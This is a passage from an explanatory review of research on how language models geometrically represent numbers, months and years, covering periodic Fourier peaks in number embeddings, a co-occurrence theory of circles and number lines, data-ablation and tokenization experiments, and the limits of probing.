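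Separate circles for each digit differ slightly from the waves in Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula. On a circle for the tens digit, 50 and 59 share a point and 49 is 36° away. On a smooth circle with a period of 100, 49 and 50 are only 3.6° apart and 59 is further on. The two are hard to distinguish by high probe accuracy, because rotating the smooth circle back by about 16° and rounding to the nearest tenth of a turn gives the correct tens digit for every number.

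Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, looked for waves in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. They trained probes to identify numbers from their embeddings. Because a model has only one embedding for each number, they tested the probes on numbers left out of training. A probe built from sine and cosine waves identified these numbers almost perfectly for most models, and did better than probes for value, log value or binary digits. It failed completely when the researchers shuffled the embeddings. Waves with long periods can also trace a smooth number line, so the probe's success doesn't by itself establish short periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The Fourier transforms of most models' embeddings have a few strong peaks, which are better evidence of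 a regular wave pattern.

OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings showed little sign of waves, and the probe did badly on them. Yet the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions, fewer than the smaller OLMo 2 models. Accurate addition evidently doesn't require wave-like embeddings, though the model might still form waves in its later layers. In Llama 3 1B, the waves seemed to help. Kadlčík and colleagues took four numbers that the probe had misread and adjusted their embeddings to fit the wave pattern. The model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

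In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models and found that all of them had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number of top frequencies that all eight had in common. The embeddings of randomly chosen word pieces showed no such overlap. Wave-based probes also recovered numbers from hidden states in ordinary prose, such as recipes and medical texts, with over 90% accuracy in most cases. The researchers left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, so they didn't retest the OLMo exception.

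Their probe also identified 11 of the 12 months in every model they tested, each time after training on the other eleven. Waves are therefore not specific to arithmetic, and text statistics could account for them in both months and numbers. Arithmetic doesn't favour a period of 10, so the most direct explanation for it is decimal notation, and another is the higher frequency of round numbers. A period of 2 fits arithmetic and notation equally well. However, notation alone doesn't explain why the digits form a circle, because the characters 9 and 0 are no more alike than 9 and 4. They become neighbours only through counting or through texts where consecutive numbers appear in similar places.

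A model might also have such patterns only because it is preparing to write an answer in digits. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) tests this in multimodal models, which take inputs besides text. Removing the part of the hidden states from which the model reads digits left a shared numerical geometry in place.

### Numbers that look alike

The last pattern comes from models' similarity ratings. Marjieh and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. On average, the logarithmic distance between the numbers explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings, and edit distance explained about 21%. Together they explained 73%, with an overlap of about nine percentage points. Replacing logarithmic distance with plain difference reduced the combined figure to 57%.

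Context changed the relative strength of the two influences but eliminated neither. Edit distance alone explained 31% when the prompt used programming notation to mark the numbers as strings, and 16% when it marked them as integers. Linear probes recovered both kinds of distance from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states just before the model gave its rating. Both numbers were already in the prompt by then, so the probes may have detected the result of a comparison rather than the arrangement of the numbers' own vectors.

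Marjieh and colleagues then tested three of the models with numbers written in base 4 and base 8. Edit distance became more important for the two larger models, whereas a model that worked out the values would give the same ratings in every base. For Llama-3.1-70B, edit distance explained 11% of the variance in base 10 and 37% in base 4, while the share for logarithmic distance fell from 78% to 34%. These models seem to have relied more on the strings when the notation was less familiar. Arithmetic doesn't predict that edit distance would matter in any base, but decimal notation predicts it in base 10, and text statistics may contribute where similar-looking numerals have similar uses.

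In the test-tube task, where the string closer in edit distance is the wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B chose it 37% of the time for three-digit numbers and 47% for five-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B chose it 11% and 19% of the time, and GPT-4o less than 1% for both lengths. But edit distance explained 36% of the variance in GPT-4o's base-10 similarity ratings, more than three times as much as it did for Llama-3.1-70B. So a model can rate numerals as similar because they share digits and still choose by quantity when the task requires it.

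## How can word co-occurrence alone produce circles and number lines?

Language models' vectors for months contain waves much like those in their vectors for numbers, so the cause may have nothing to do with arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues trace such patterns to how often words appear near each other. Their theory concerns word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single fixed vector and learn only from pairs of nearby words. These models have no layers that could compute a sum or step through a calendar, so a circle in their vectors can come only from the co-occurrence counts.

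### From counts to vectors

For each pair of words i and j, the theory uses a normalised co-occurrence,

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j)].

Like the pointwise mutual information, M is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, but M always lies between −2 and 2. The two measures are close. For example, when the pointwise mutual information is 1.4, M is 1.2.

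Training pulls the vectors of words that often appear together closer and pushes other vectors apart. It ends when the dot product of the vectors for words i and j, which is large when they point the same way, is as close to M(i, j) as the number of dimensions allows. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked out the final vectors from the corpus statistics alone, using a close approximation of word2vec.

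Their solution treats the values of M for all pairs of words as a square table, or matrix. An eigenvector of the matrix has one value per word, and multiplying it by the matrix changes only its scale. The scale factor is its eigenvalue. Each word's value in an eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of that word's vector. A model with 300 dimensions keeps only the 300 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

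Karkada and colleagues then assume that, for certain families of words, M(i, j) depends only on the distance between i and j. They call this translation symmetry. January and February, for example, should appear together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December.

### A cycle of four items

An invented example shows how this assumption leads to a circle. Suppose the four seasons have a normalised co-occurrence of 1 at distance 0, 0.4 at distance 1 and 0.1 at distance 2.

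| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for spring, 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for autumn, and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for the other two seasons. The result is the original pattern times 0.9, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The matrix has four eigenvectors in all.

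| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.9 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.9 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.3 |

The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 are the cosine and sine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying by √0.9 puts spring at about (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67). These are four evenly spaced points on a circle.

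The first pattern moves all four points equally, so researchers remove it when they subtract the average vector, as they usually do. The last pattern moves spring and autumn by 0.27 in one direction and summer and winter by 0.27 in the other, which bends the circle into a saddle. With all four coordinates, the dot products match the table exactly. For example, the dot product of spring and summer is 0.475 + 0 + 0 − 0.075 = 0.4.

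The same argument works for a cycle of any length. Take a wave whose value at item n is cos(kn). The items d steps ahead and d steps behind together contribute

C(d)·[cos(k(n + d)) + cos(k(n − d))] = 2C(d)·cos(kd)·cos(kn),

where C(d) is the normalised co-occurrence at distance d. Each distance therefore returns the same wave at a different strength, and the matrix as a whole only rescales it.

Which wave dominates depends on how co-occurrence changes with distance. If we swap the values so that neighbouring seasons have 0.1 and opposite seasons have 0.4, the circle's eigenvalue falls to 0.6 and the alternating pattern's rises to 1.2. The vectors would then mainly separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

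### Longer cycles and open sequences

For months and years, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval. In a long sequence, a wave that oscillates at rate k then has an amplitude proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

where a larger σ means that co-occurrence falls more slowly. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes, so the slowest pair dominates and the months lie close to a circle.

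An open sequence such as historical years also gives waves, but they have to fit the two ends, where items have neighbours on only one side. The slowest wave is low towards one end and high towards the other, and the next is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotting these two waves against each other gives an open curve like a horseshoe. Faster waves add the ripples that researchers see when they plot more dimensions.

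A linear probe can still read the year from such a curve, because a sum of waves can approximate a steadily rising line. According to the theory, the probe's relative squared error should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of coordinates it uses, and the researchers confirmed this for the years 1900 to 2020. A linear probe can therefore recover numbers even when the number line is strongly curved.

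### Tests on months and years

The researchers built word embeddings from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, counting words as near each other if they were at most 16 words apart. They also took hidden states from Google's Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "In the year 1776". In both the embeddings and the hidden states, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open loop, as the theory predicted. It matched the waves' shapes and relative sizes well but usually missed their overall scale. The theory's proofs cover only word embeddings, so the match with Gemma is an empirical finding.

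Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the month circle independently in another collection of Wikipedia articles. They recorded only which words occurred in each chunk of text. The 12 months already formed a circle when plotted along the two directions in which these records varied most across months, before any network had learned from them. The circle also appeared in a network that had to compress the records. In a further test on artificial data, the circular arrangement of 12 items disappeared as the network gained enough dimensions to store them separately, which suggests that compression matters.

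The curve for years departs from its predicted shape, with kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars that those years have atypical co-occurrences. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but it joined the circle in Gemma when the prompt made clear that it was a month. Gemma also gave similar vectors to years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to its tokenizer, which splits years into digits, so decimal notation adds a pattern that doesn't come from the intervals between years.

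### Removing the month–month co-occurrences

If the circle depended only on how often months appear with each other, deleting that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set the normalised co-occurrence of every pair of months to zero and computed the embeddings again. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products of their vectors even came close to the original month–month values, which were no longer in the table. (The experiment altered the table of statistics, which is a less direct test than retraining a model on altered text.)

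The researchers' explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year, which also affects many other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that word i is most common at time t_i, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)·[1 + g(t − t_i)],

where g is a hump that is highest at zero. If words occur independently of each other at any given time of year, averaging over the whole year gives

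P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·[1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K depends on how far the two words' humps overlap. Co-occurrence then depends only on the interval between the words' peaks, so translation symmetry follows from the hidden variable and no longer has to be assumed.

This also explains why the circle survives the deletion of the month–month values. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. "December" and "January" keep similar vectors because both still appear with "ski". The months again formed a circle in a table with only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, still without month–month values. With the number words from "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. Prieto and colleagues' network also placed "Christmas" and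 "summer" in line with the months in which people mention them.

### Other kinds of symmetry

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from cycles and lines to any symmetry group. A symmetry group is a set of reversible changes that can be applied one after another, such as moving every month forward by the same number of steps. If these changes leave the co-occurrences the same, the group's building blocks, called irreducible representations, determine the coordinates of the vectors. For a cycle, the building blocks are sines and cosines.

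One test of the theory uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetry here consists of transposition, which shifts every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. It accounts for 82% of the variation in the chords' co-occurrences. The theory predicts that the leading coordinates form the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

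Another test used stars and constellations, whose names might co-occur at rates that depend only on the angle between them in the sky. In four astronomy books totaling 131,000 tokens, vectors built from co-occurrence had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. But in a general Wikipedia sample about 130 times as large, where most uses of the words had nothing to do with the sky, co-occurrence had almost no correlation with the angles (0.01). A family of words can therefore have a symmetry in one kind of writing and not in another, which matters for numerals because they have so many uses.

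Storan and colleagues caution that many families of words will lack this symmetry. Other structures in text produce other shapes. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the parallelograms behind word analogies from attributes with separate values, such as singular and plural. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the eigenvector method to trees of categories.

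### Two readings of the geometry

One interpretation is that the month circle is a compressed summary of text statistics, since the derivation uses only counts and would give the same vectors for twelve nonsense words with the same counts. The other is that the model has recovered the time of year, the variable that generates those counts.

The deletion experiment rules out a narrow version of the first reading, in which the circle only copies how often months appear together. But the information that restored the circle also came from text, through words such as "ski". The circle would therefore survive the deletion whether it summarizes all the co-occurrences or represents the time of year. The two readings predict the same result here because the time of year is the hidden variable that explains the co-occurrences.

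The two readings differ more clearly over the kinks in the curve for years. Time passed at the same rate during the world wars as before them, so a representation of time should space those years evenly. The kinks are therefore errors if the curve represents time, but accurate if it represents the statistics of Wikipedia's text. The curve follows the text where the text and the calendar diverge, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a representation of time learned from uneven evidence could contain errors of this kind.

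Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested a stronger version of the second reading using the days of the week. If the circle of weekdays represents continuous time, a point between Wednesday and Thursday should stand for a time between them. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and shifted the weekday's vector along the circle towards the next or previous day. This barely changed the hour the model predicted, whereas an equally large shift in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Mentioning a time of day moved a weekday's vector around the circle by at most 6.3°, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", also moved it.

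Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is evidence against the model having recovered continuous time, though it could still have recovered which day it is. Separate states would be unsurprising for whole numbers, because there is no whole number between 6 and 7.

Neither reading implies that a model uses its circles to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" with the base-10 mechanism it ordinarily uses for addition.

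The hidden variable is less clear for numbers. It could be the size of the quantity a writer has in mind, but an hour, a date or a preference for round figures also affects which numeral appears. Even if a model recovers the variables behind the text, some of them may be conventions of writing and timekeeping rather than part of arithmetic.

### Plain integers

Karkada and colleagues list number lines among the open sequences that their theory should cover, but they didn't test it on plain integers. Their historical years are written as integers but refer to dates. The appendices use number words only as the non-seasonal control in the month experiment. Storan and colleagues didn't test integers either.

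The theory allows 100 to be far more common than 99, because M compares P(i, j) with P(i)·P(j). But it requires equally spaced pairs to have the same co-occurrence relative to chance. This is probably not true when spacing is measured by plain difference, since phrases like "one or two" are common and people rarely need to write "seventy-one or seventy-two".

Ratios may describe the co-occurrence of numbers better, since Rinaldi and Marelli found that number words have more similar vectors when their ratio is closer to one. If co-occurrence depended only on the ratio of two numbers, their positions in the theory would be their logarithms, giving a compressed number line. The exact formulas wouldn't apply, because they require evenly spaced items and whole numbers are unevenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. But US states are also unevenly spaced, and Karkada and colleagues still found the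 predicted gradual variation across the map in word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B and the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma.

A smooth fall in co-occurrence as numbers get further apart can't explain the peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in models' number vectors. It produces waves that get steadily weaker as their periods get shorter, so a period of 10 wouldn't stand out from 9 or 11. For the theory to produce a peak at 10, co-occurrence would have to rise again for numbers ten apart, much as it rose for opposite seasons in the altered example. This could happen if round numbers tend to appear with other round numbers, but then 50 and 60 would co-occur more than 51 and 61, which breaks the symmetry because co-occurrence would no longer depend only on the distance between numbers.

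The closest test on integers is by Fu and colleagues, who trained word2vec on 10 billion tokens of web text and examined its vectors for 0 to 999. The vectors had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, but a probe for the last digit reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29, compared with 0.85 for their best language model, trained on the same text. Simple co-occurrence therefore accounts for some of the last-digit information, but apparently not most of it. Fu and colleagues also found the same peaks in how often each numeral appears. M largely cancels out these frequencies, so at least some of the wave pattern in number vectors could come from something the theory doesn't cover.

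Frequency could also produce a number line without co-occurrence, through efficient coding. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) derives the version in which each number gets space in proportion to its frequency. Round numbers could distinguish this account from one based on ratios. With the British National Corpus counts, the frequency account makes the step from 99 to 100 about 17 times as long as the step from 98 to 99, while the ratio account makes the two steps nearly equal.

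How well the co-occurrence theory fits a model's representations of other concepts is also a poor guide to how the model represents integers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) examines how the similarity that 24 text-embedding models assign to pairs of numbers relates to the numbers' values and written forms. In 19 models, similarity was more closely related to written form than to value. EmbeddingGemma, whose map of US states fitted the co-occurrence theory, had one of the strongest relations to written form and one of the weakest to numerical distance.

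## Which properties of the training data does the number geometry depend on?

The co-occurrence theory doesn't explain why number vectors have peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. To look for the cause, Fu and colleagues trained some small language models on text they had altered in controlled ways and others only on addition problems. They measured how strongly the resulting embeddings repeat with a given period and whether a probe can read a number's residue from them. Earlier studies often treated these two properties as one.

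### Peaks and readable residues

The first measure comes from a Fourier transform of the embeddings of the numbers 0 to N − 1. For a frequency ν, in cycles per number, the transform is

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n)·exp(−2πiνn), summed over n.

It is large when the vectors rise and fall in step with a wave of that frequency. A pattern can repeat every T numbers without being a smooth wave, so the measure adds up the power of every wave that fits a whole number of times into T:

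Φ_T = ‖F_{1/T}‖² + ‖F_{2/T}‖² + … + ‖F_{(T−1)/T}‖².

For T = 10, this sum includes the waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2.

The second measure is the kappa score of a linear probe for n mod T, which Fu and colleagues report as a percentage.

The two measures can disagree because Φ_T depends only on averages. If we group the numbers by residue mod T and average the vectors in each class, Φ_T is N times the mean squared distance of these averages from the overall average. A probe has to classify individual numbers, so its success also depends on how widely the vectors in each class scatter around their average.

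A one-coordinate example shows the difference. Let e(n) = Ar + Bm, where r is the last digit of n and m is the block number (the count of complete tens). For 357, r is 7 and m is 35. The table uses A = 5 and two values of B.

| Number | r | m | e(n) with B = 0.03 | e(n) with B = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 35.03 | 66 |
| 18 | 8 | 1 | 40.03 | 71 |
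| 997 | 7 | 99 | 37.97 | 3,104 |

With B = 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a probe can separate them perfectly. With B = 31, the numbers ending in 7 range from 35 to 3,104, and numbers with the other nine last digits are mixed in among them. A linear probe for ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals, and any long interval contains all ten last digits about equally often, so the probe's accuracy can't rise much above 11%, compared with 10% for guessing.

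Yet Φ₁₀ is the same in both cases, because the block term moves all ten class averages by the same amount. Even with B = 31, the power at a period of 10 is about 2.6 times as high as at neighbouring frequencies, so a plot would still show a peak.

The example works only because both terms lie along one direction. If the block number had a separate direction, a probe could exclude it. Real embeddings have many directions, and how well a probe can recover the residue depends on how much unrelated variation lies along the directions that carry it.

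Fu and colleagues prove that, for any period T, there are embeddings with arbitrarily large Φ_T and readability arbitrarily close to chance. A peak is therefore not sufficient for a readable residue. They also prove that it is necessary, in the sense that the class averages coincide when Φ_T is zero, so a probe that relies on differences between averages fails. Some linear probes can still beat chance. The repeating pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 has no power at period 2, but a cut at 0.5 sorts 75% of numbers correctly into even and odd.

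### What frequency alone produces

Fu and colleagues found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. Numeral frequencies show the same peaks, so the peaks alone are not evidence that a model has learned anything about numbers except how common their numerals are.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Direction of Ignorance* how frequencies could enter the vectors. A language model uses a vector for each token to score it as a possible continuation. In models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, a single direction among these vectors encodes the logarithm of each token's frequency. This direction forms early in training, and the models rely on it more when the context gives them few clues. Liu and colleagues don't discuss numerals, but Fu and colleagues' models use the same vectors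 to score and embed tokens, so a frequency direction would carry the peaks into the number embeddings. It wouldn't make the last digit readable, since a common numeral may be round, like 50, or just small, like 13.

Fu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and one of the trained models behaved much as if it had learned only frequencies. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, can draw directly on all the earlier tokens when it updates each token. The other three, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and LSTM (the oldest of the four designs), instead carry forward a running summary of the text.

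In the best runs, kappa for the last digit was 85.4 for the transformer, 80.1 for Mamba-2 and 77.8 for Gated DeltaNet. It was near zero for the LSTM, although the LSTM's spectrum had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer's. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the numeral frequencies.

The other networks learned readable last digits from the same text, so the text did not cause the LSTM's failure. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output, raised the LSTM's kappa to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd and even. Changing the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, from Muon to AdamW lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1. A low score for one model therefore doesn't show that the structure is missing from its training data.

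### Altering the text

To find out which statistics make the last digit readable, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer (about 300 million parameters) under conditions that each removed some information from the text. The kappa scores changed, but the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 hardly moved in any condition.

| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
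| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per sequence | 53.0 |
| One number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.3 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled from their frequencies | about 0 |

The last condition preserves only the numbers' frequencies, so "On 31 December, 12 people" might become "On 4 December, 200 people". Frequency therefore explains the peaks but not the readable digits.

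In the swapped text, the words stayed in place and the numbers came from other documents, in their original order. A list such as 1, 2, 3 would stay intact but appear among unrelated words. The score of 28.8 shows that the order of numerals in text carries some information about last digits, and the drop from 85.4 shows how much of the score depends on the surrounding words.

In the one-number condition, the researchers split the unchanged text into segments with one numeral each and blocked the model from using information from other segments. The model never processed two numerals together, so it couldn't learn from sums, lists or counting. It still scored 45.0 for the last digit and 85.9 for odd versus even.

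Much of the readable structure can thus come from the words around single numerals, even if the training text contains no arithmetical facts. Fu and colleagues don't identify the words responsible. One possibility is English ordinal endings, which depend on the numeral's last digit, apart from exceptions such as 11th and 12th. For example, "st" follows 21, 31 and 41, while "nd" follows 22, 32 and 42.

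The one-number condition also shortens the context, especially where numerals are close together, because the segment boundaries fall midway between numerals. A shorter context lowers the score by itself, as the result for 64-token windows shows, so the experiment doesn't measure exactly how much the relations between numerals contribute to the score.

Even with only one numeral per sequence, the transformer scored well above the 29.3 that word2vec reached on the unaltered text. This suggests that models can learn more about numbers from a text than simple counts of nearby words capture.

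Fu and colleagues also gave two of the models further training on addition with six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on resampled numerals. Readable residues may have helped, but resampling had also removed all the other information that text contains about numbers, including their sizes.

### Why 2, 5 and 10 stand out

Even with the original text, only some residues could be read from the transformer's embeddings. Kappa was 96.1 for T = 2, 63.5 for T = 5 and 85.4 for T = 10, but near chance for T = 3, 7 and 9. This pattern fits decimal notation rather than arithmetic, because a number's last digit determines its remainder mod 2, 5 and 10 but not mod 3, 7 or 9.

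The remainder mod 4 depends on the last two digits, and the transformer's kappa for it was 34.9. Knowing whether a number is odd or even leaves two possible remainders, and guessing between them would be right half the time, which gives a kappa of about 33. The embeddings therefore seem to contain little readable information about the remainder mod 4 beyond what the last digit provides.

The scores for T = 5 and T = 10 also suggest that the embeddings follow digits. The kappa of 85.4 for T = 10 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. A number's last digit determines its remainder mod 5, so merging the T = 10 probe's answers in pairs, such as 2 with 7, would give at least 87% accuracy for T = 5 too. But the probe trained directly on T = 5 reached only about 71%. Numbers that end in the same digit evidently form tighter groups than numbers that share only a remainder mod 5.

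The results differ for larger models. Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight pretrained models, four of which are in the table. Negative values mean the probe did worse than guessing.

| Model | Parameters | Mod 10 | Mod 3 | Mod 7 | Mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
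| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

Remainders that decimal notation doesn't display can therefore become readable, so their absence from small models doesn't show that language models in general represent only the notation. Remainders mod 3 might still come from text statistics, since numbers divisible by 3 are somewhat more common in writing. A model could also get remainders mod 3 and mod 9 by adding up the digits, because a number and its digit sum leave the same remainder.

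Neither explanation works for 7, because Pajot and colleagues found no extra frequency for multiples of 7 among the numbers up to 99, and adding up the digits doesn't give the remainder. DeepSeek-V3's score of 84.4 is therefore the best sign in these results of arithmetic structure beyond the final digits. But it was the only one of the eight models with a high score for 7, and a probe could pick up a weak wave that the model never uses. The residues mod 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly readable in all eight models, so the notation seems to determine which residues a model learns most easily.

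### Training on addition alone

Web text mixes arithmetic, decimal numerals and human writing habits. To remove the writing habits, Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from random weights on addition problems alone. They computed the training loss only on the answers.

In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split long numerals into groups of three. The embeddings developed sharp peaks, and probes read the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with either optimizer. In another version, the problems covered all pairs of numbers whose sum was at most 999, so every number was a single token. The peaks varied between runs, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run learned to solve new problems only after a long delay, and another never did.

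The explanation lies in what happens when a sum overflows a token. Take 123,456 + 234,789 = 358,245. The last groups add up to 456 + 789 = 1,245, but the model has to write 245 and carry 1 to the next group. If a_i and b_i are the groups in a given position, the group in the answer is

c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000,

where γ_i is the carry, 0 or 1. The model has to treat 1,245 and 245 as equivalent, as on a circle with 1,000 positions. Because it scores possible answers with the same vectors that serve as embeddings, training pushes those vectors towards patterns that repeat every 1,000 numbers, or every 2, 5 or 10, which divide 1,000. Seven does not. When no sum exceeds 999, nothing overflows, so the problems put no such pressure on the embeddings.

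A further test used six-digit addition throughout and varied only how the numbers were divided into tokens. The residues became readable when the tokenizer used groups of three digits, but not when most six-digit numbers were single tokens.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separate the effect of the tokens a model reads from the effect of those it has to produce. They trained four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, with numbers written units digit first. Some models read one token per digit but answered with one token for the whole number, and others did the opposite. When a model had to produce the whole answer at once, probes of the hidden states at the equals sign could recover all three digits of the answer by the last layer. When it answered digit by digit, they could recover only the units digit, since the model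 could work out the others later. The way the models read the numbers made little difference. These results fit the overflow explanation, in which the pressure also comes from the tokens of the answer.

Fu and colleagues also varied the base, writing six-digit addition problems in base 10, 15 or 16. The readable residues were those mod 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and those mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. The residue mod 3 was unreadable in the small models trained on web text but became readable in base 15, where the last digit determines it, so it is no harder in itself.

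In base 16, however, the peaks appeared at irregular periods and the probes did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the base has to be a product of numbers with no common divisor, such as 2 × 5 or 3 × 5. The remainder mod 10, for example, splits into independent remainders mod 2 and mod 5, which a model can learn separately. Sixteen has no such factors. This explanation is incomplete because the last digit in base 16 still determines whether a number is odd or even, and overflow should favour that distinction as much as it does in base 10. The base therefore determines the periods in two of the three cases tested, but the base 16 result remains unexplained.

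These experiments support the view that the particular periods in number embeddings come from decimal notation, since changing the base or the tokens changes the geometry while arithmetic stays the same. But arithmetic also contributes to the geometry. The models acquired the pattern by learning to add, and remainders are part of arithmetic, although which remainders the task requires depends on the notation.

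They also show that human writing isn't necessary for readable last digits, because the problems contain no words, dates or prices. The one-number condition shows that arithmetic practice isn't necessary either. Since both kinds of training can lead to readable last digits, we can't tell how a model acquired them just by finding them.

### What embeddings leave out

A number has its own embedding only if the tokenizer treats it as a single token. GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999, and Qwen models have them only for the ten digits. A number's token can also appear as part of a longer number. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, GPT-style tokenizers split long numerals into groups of three digits from the left, which would turn 1984 into 198 and 4. The embedding of "4" would then partly reflect how people write about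 the year 1984.

Researchers have to study longer numbers through hidden states. Fu and colleagues probed the hidden state of the last token for numbers up to 999,999, halfway through seven pretrained models. The probes recovered the last digit with kappa scores of at least 98, and the last three digits together with scores of at least 88. Probes for the remainder mod 7 again performed at chance. Decimal digits are therefore prominent in hidden states as well as in embeddings, though DeepSeek-V3 was not among these seven models.

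A residue that is missing from the embeddings may also appear later in processing. Baeumel and colleagues probed answers that models had computed and could read all the digits, even though the models produced three-digit numbers as single tokens. Fu and colleagues probed the stored vectors for numerals in models with the same kind of output and found no readable residues. In *Beyond the Readout*, the circle for the last digit of a computed sum or difference is almost absent at layer 34 and emerges at layer 35. Probing embeddings can't show when such a pattern forms or what the model does with it.

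Fu and colleagues also used the altered texts to test only repeating patterns. They did not measure whether a compressed number line remains when numerals lose their context, so their experiments do not show whether that line depends on frequency, the surrounding words or both.

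## Which structure do models use when they calculate?

A probe can read a pattern from a model's hidden states even if nothing later in the model depends on it. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for a number's size and one for whether it is odd, and the next layer uses only the size. A probe could identify odd numbers perfectly, but changing the second coordinate wouldn't change the output. The pattern might be left over from earlier processing, or the model might use it for some other task.

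Researchers can test whether a model uses a property through amnesic probing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as deleting the information that a probe reads from a hidden state and measuring the effect on the model's output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) also deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), that work found no correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how important the property is to the task. Similarly, in the layer where Cacioli's number line was clearest, shifting hidden states along it had little more effect than a random shift.

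Removal shows whether the model needs the information, while activation patching shows whether putting it into another prompt is enough to change the answer.

### Circles for days and months

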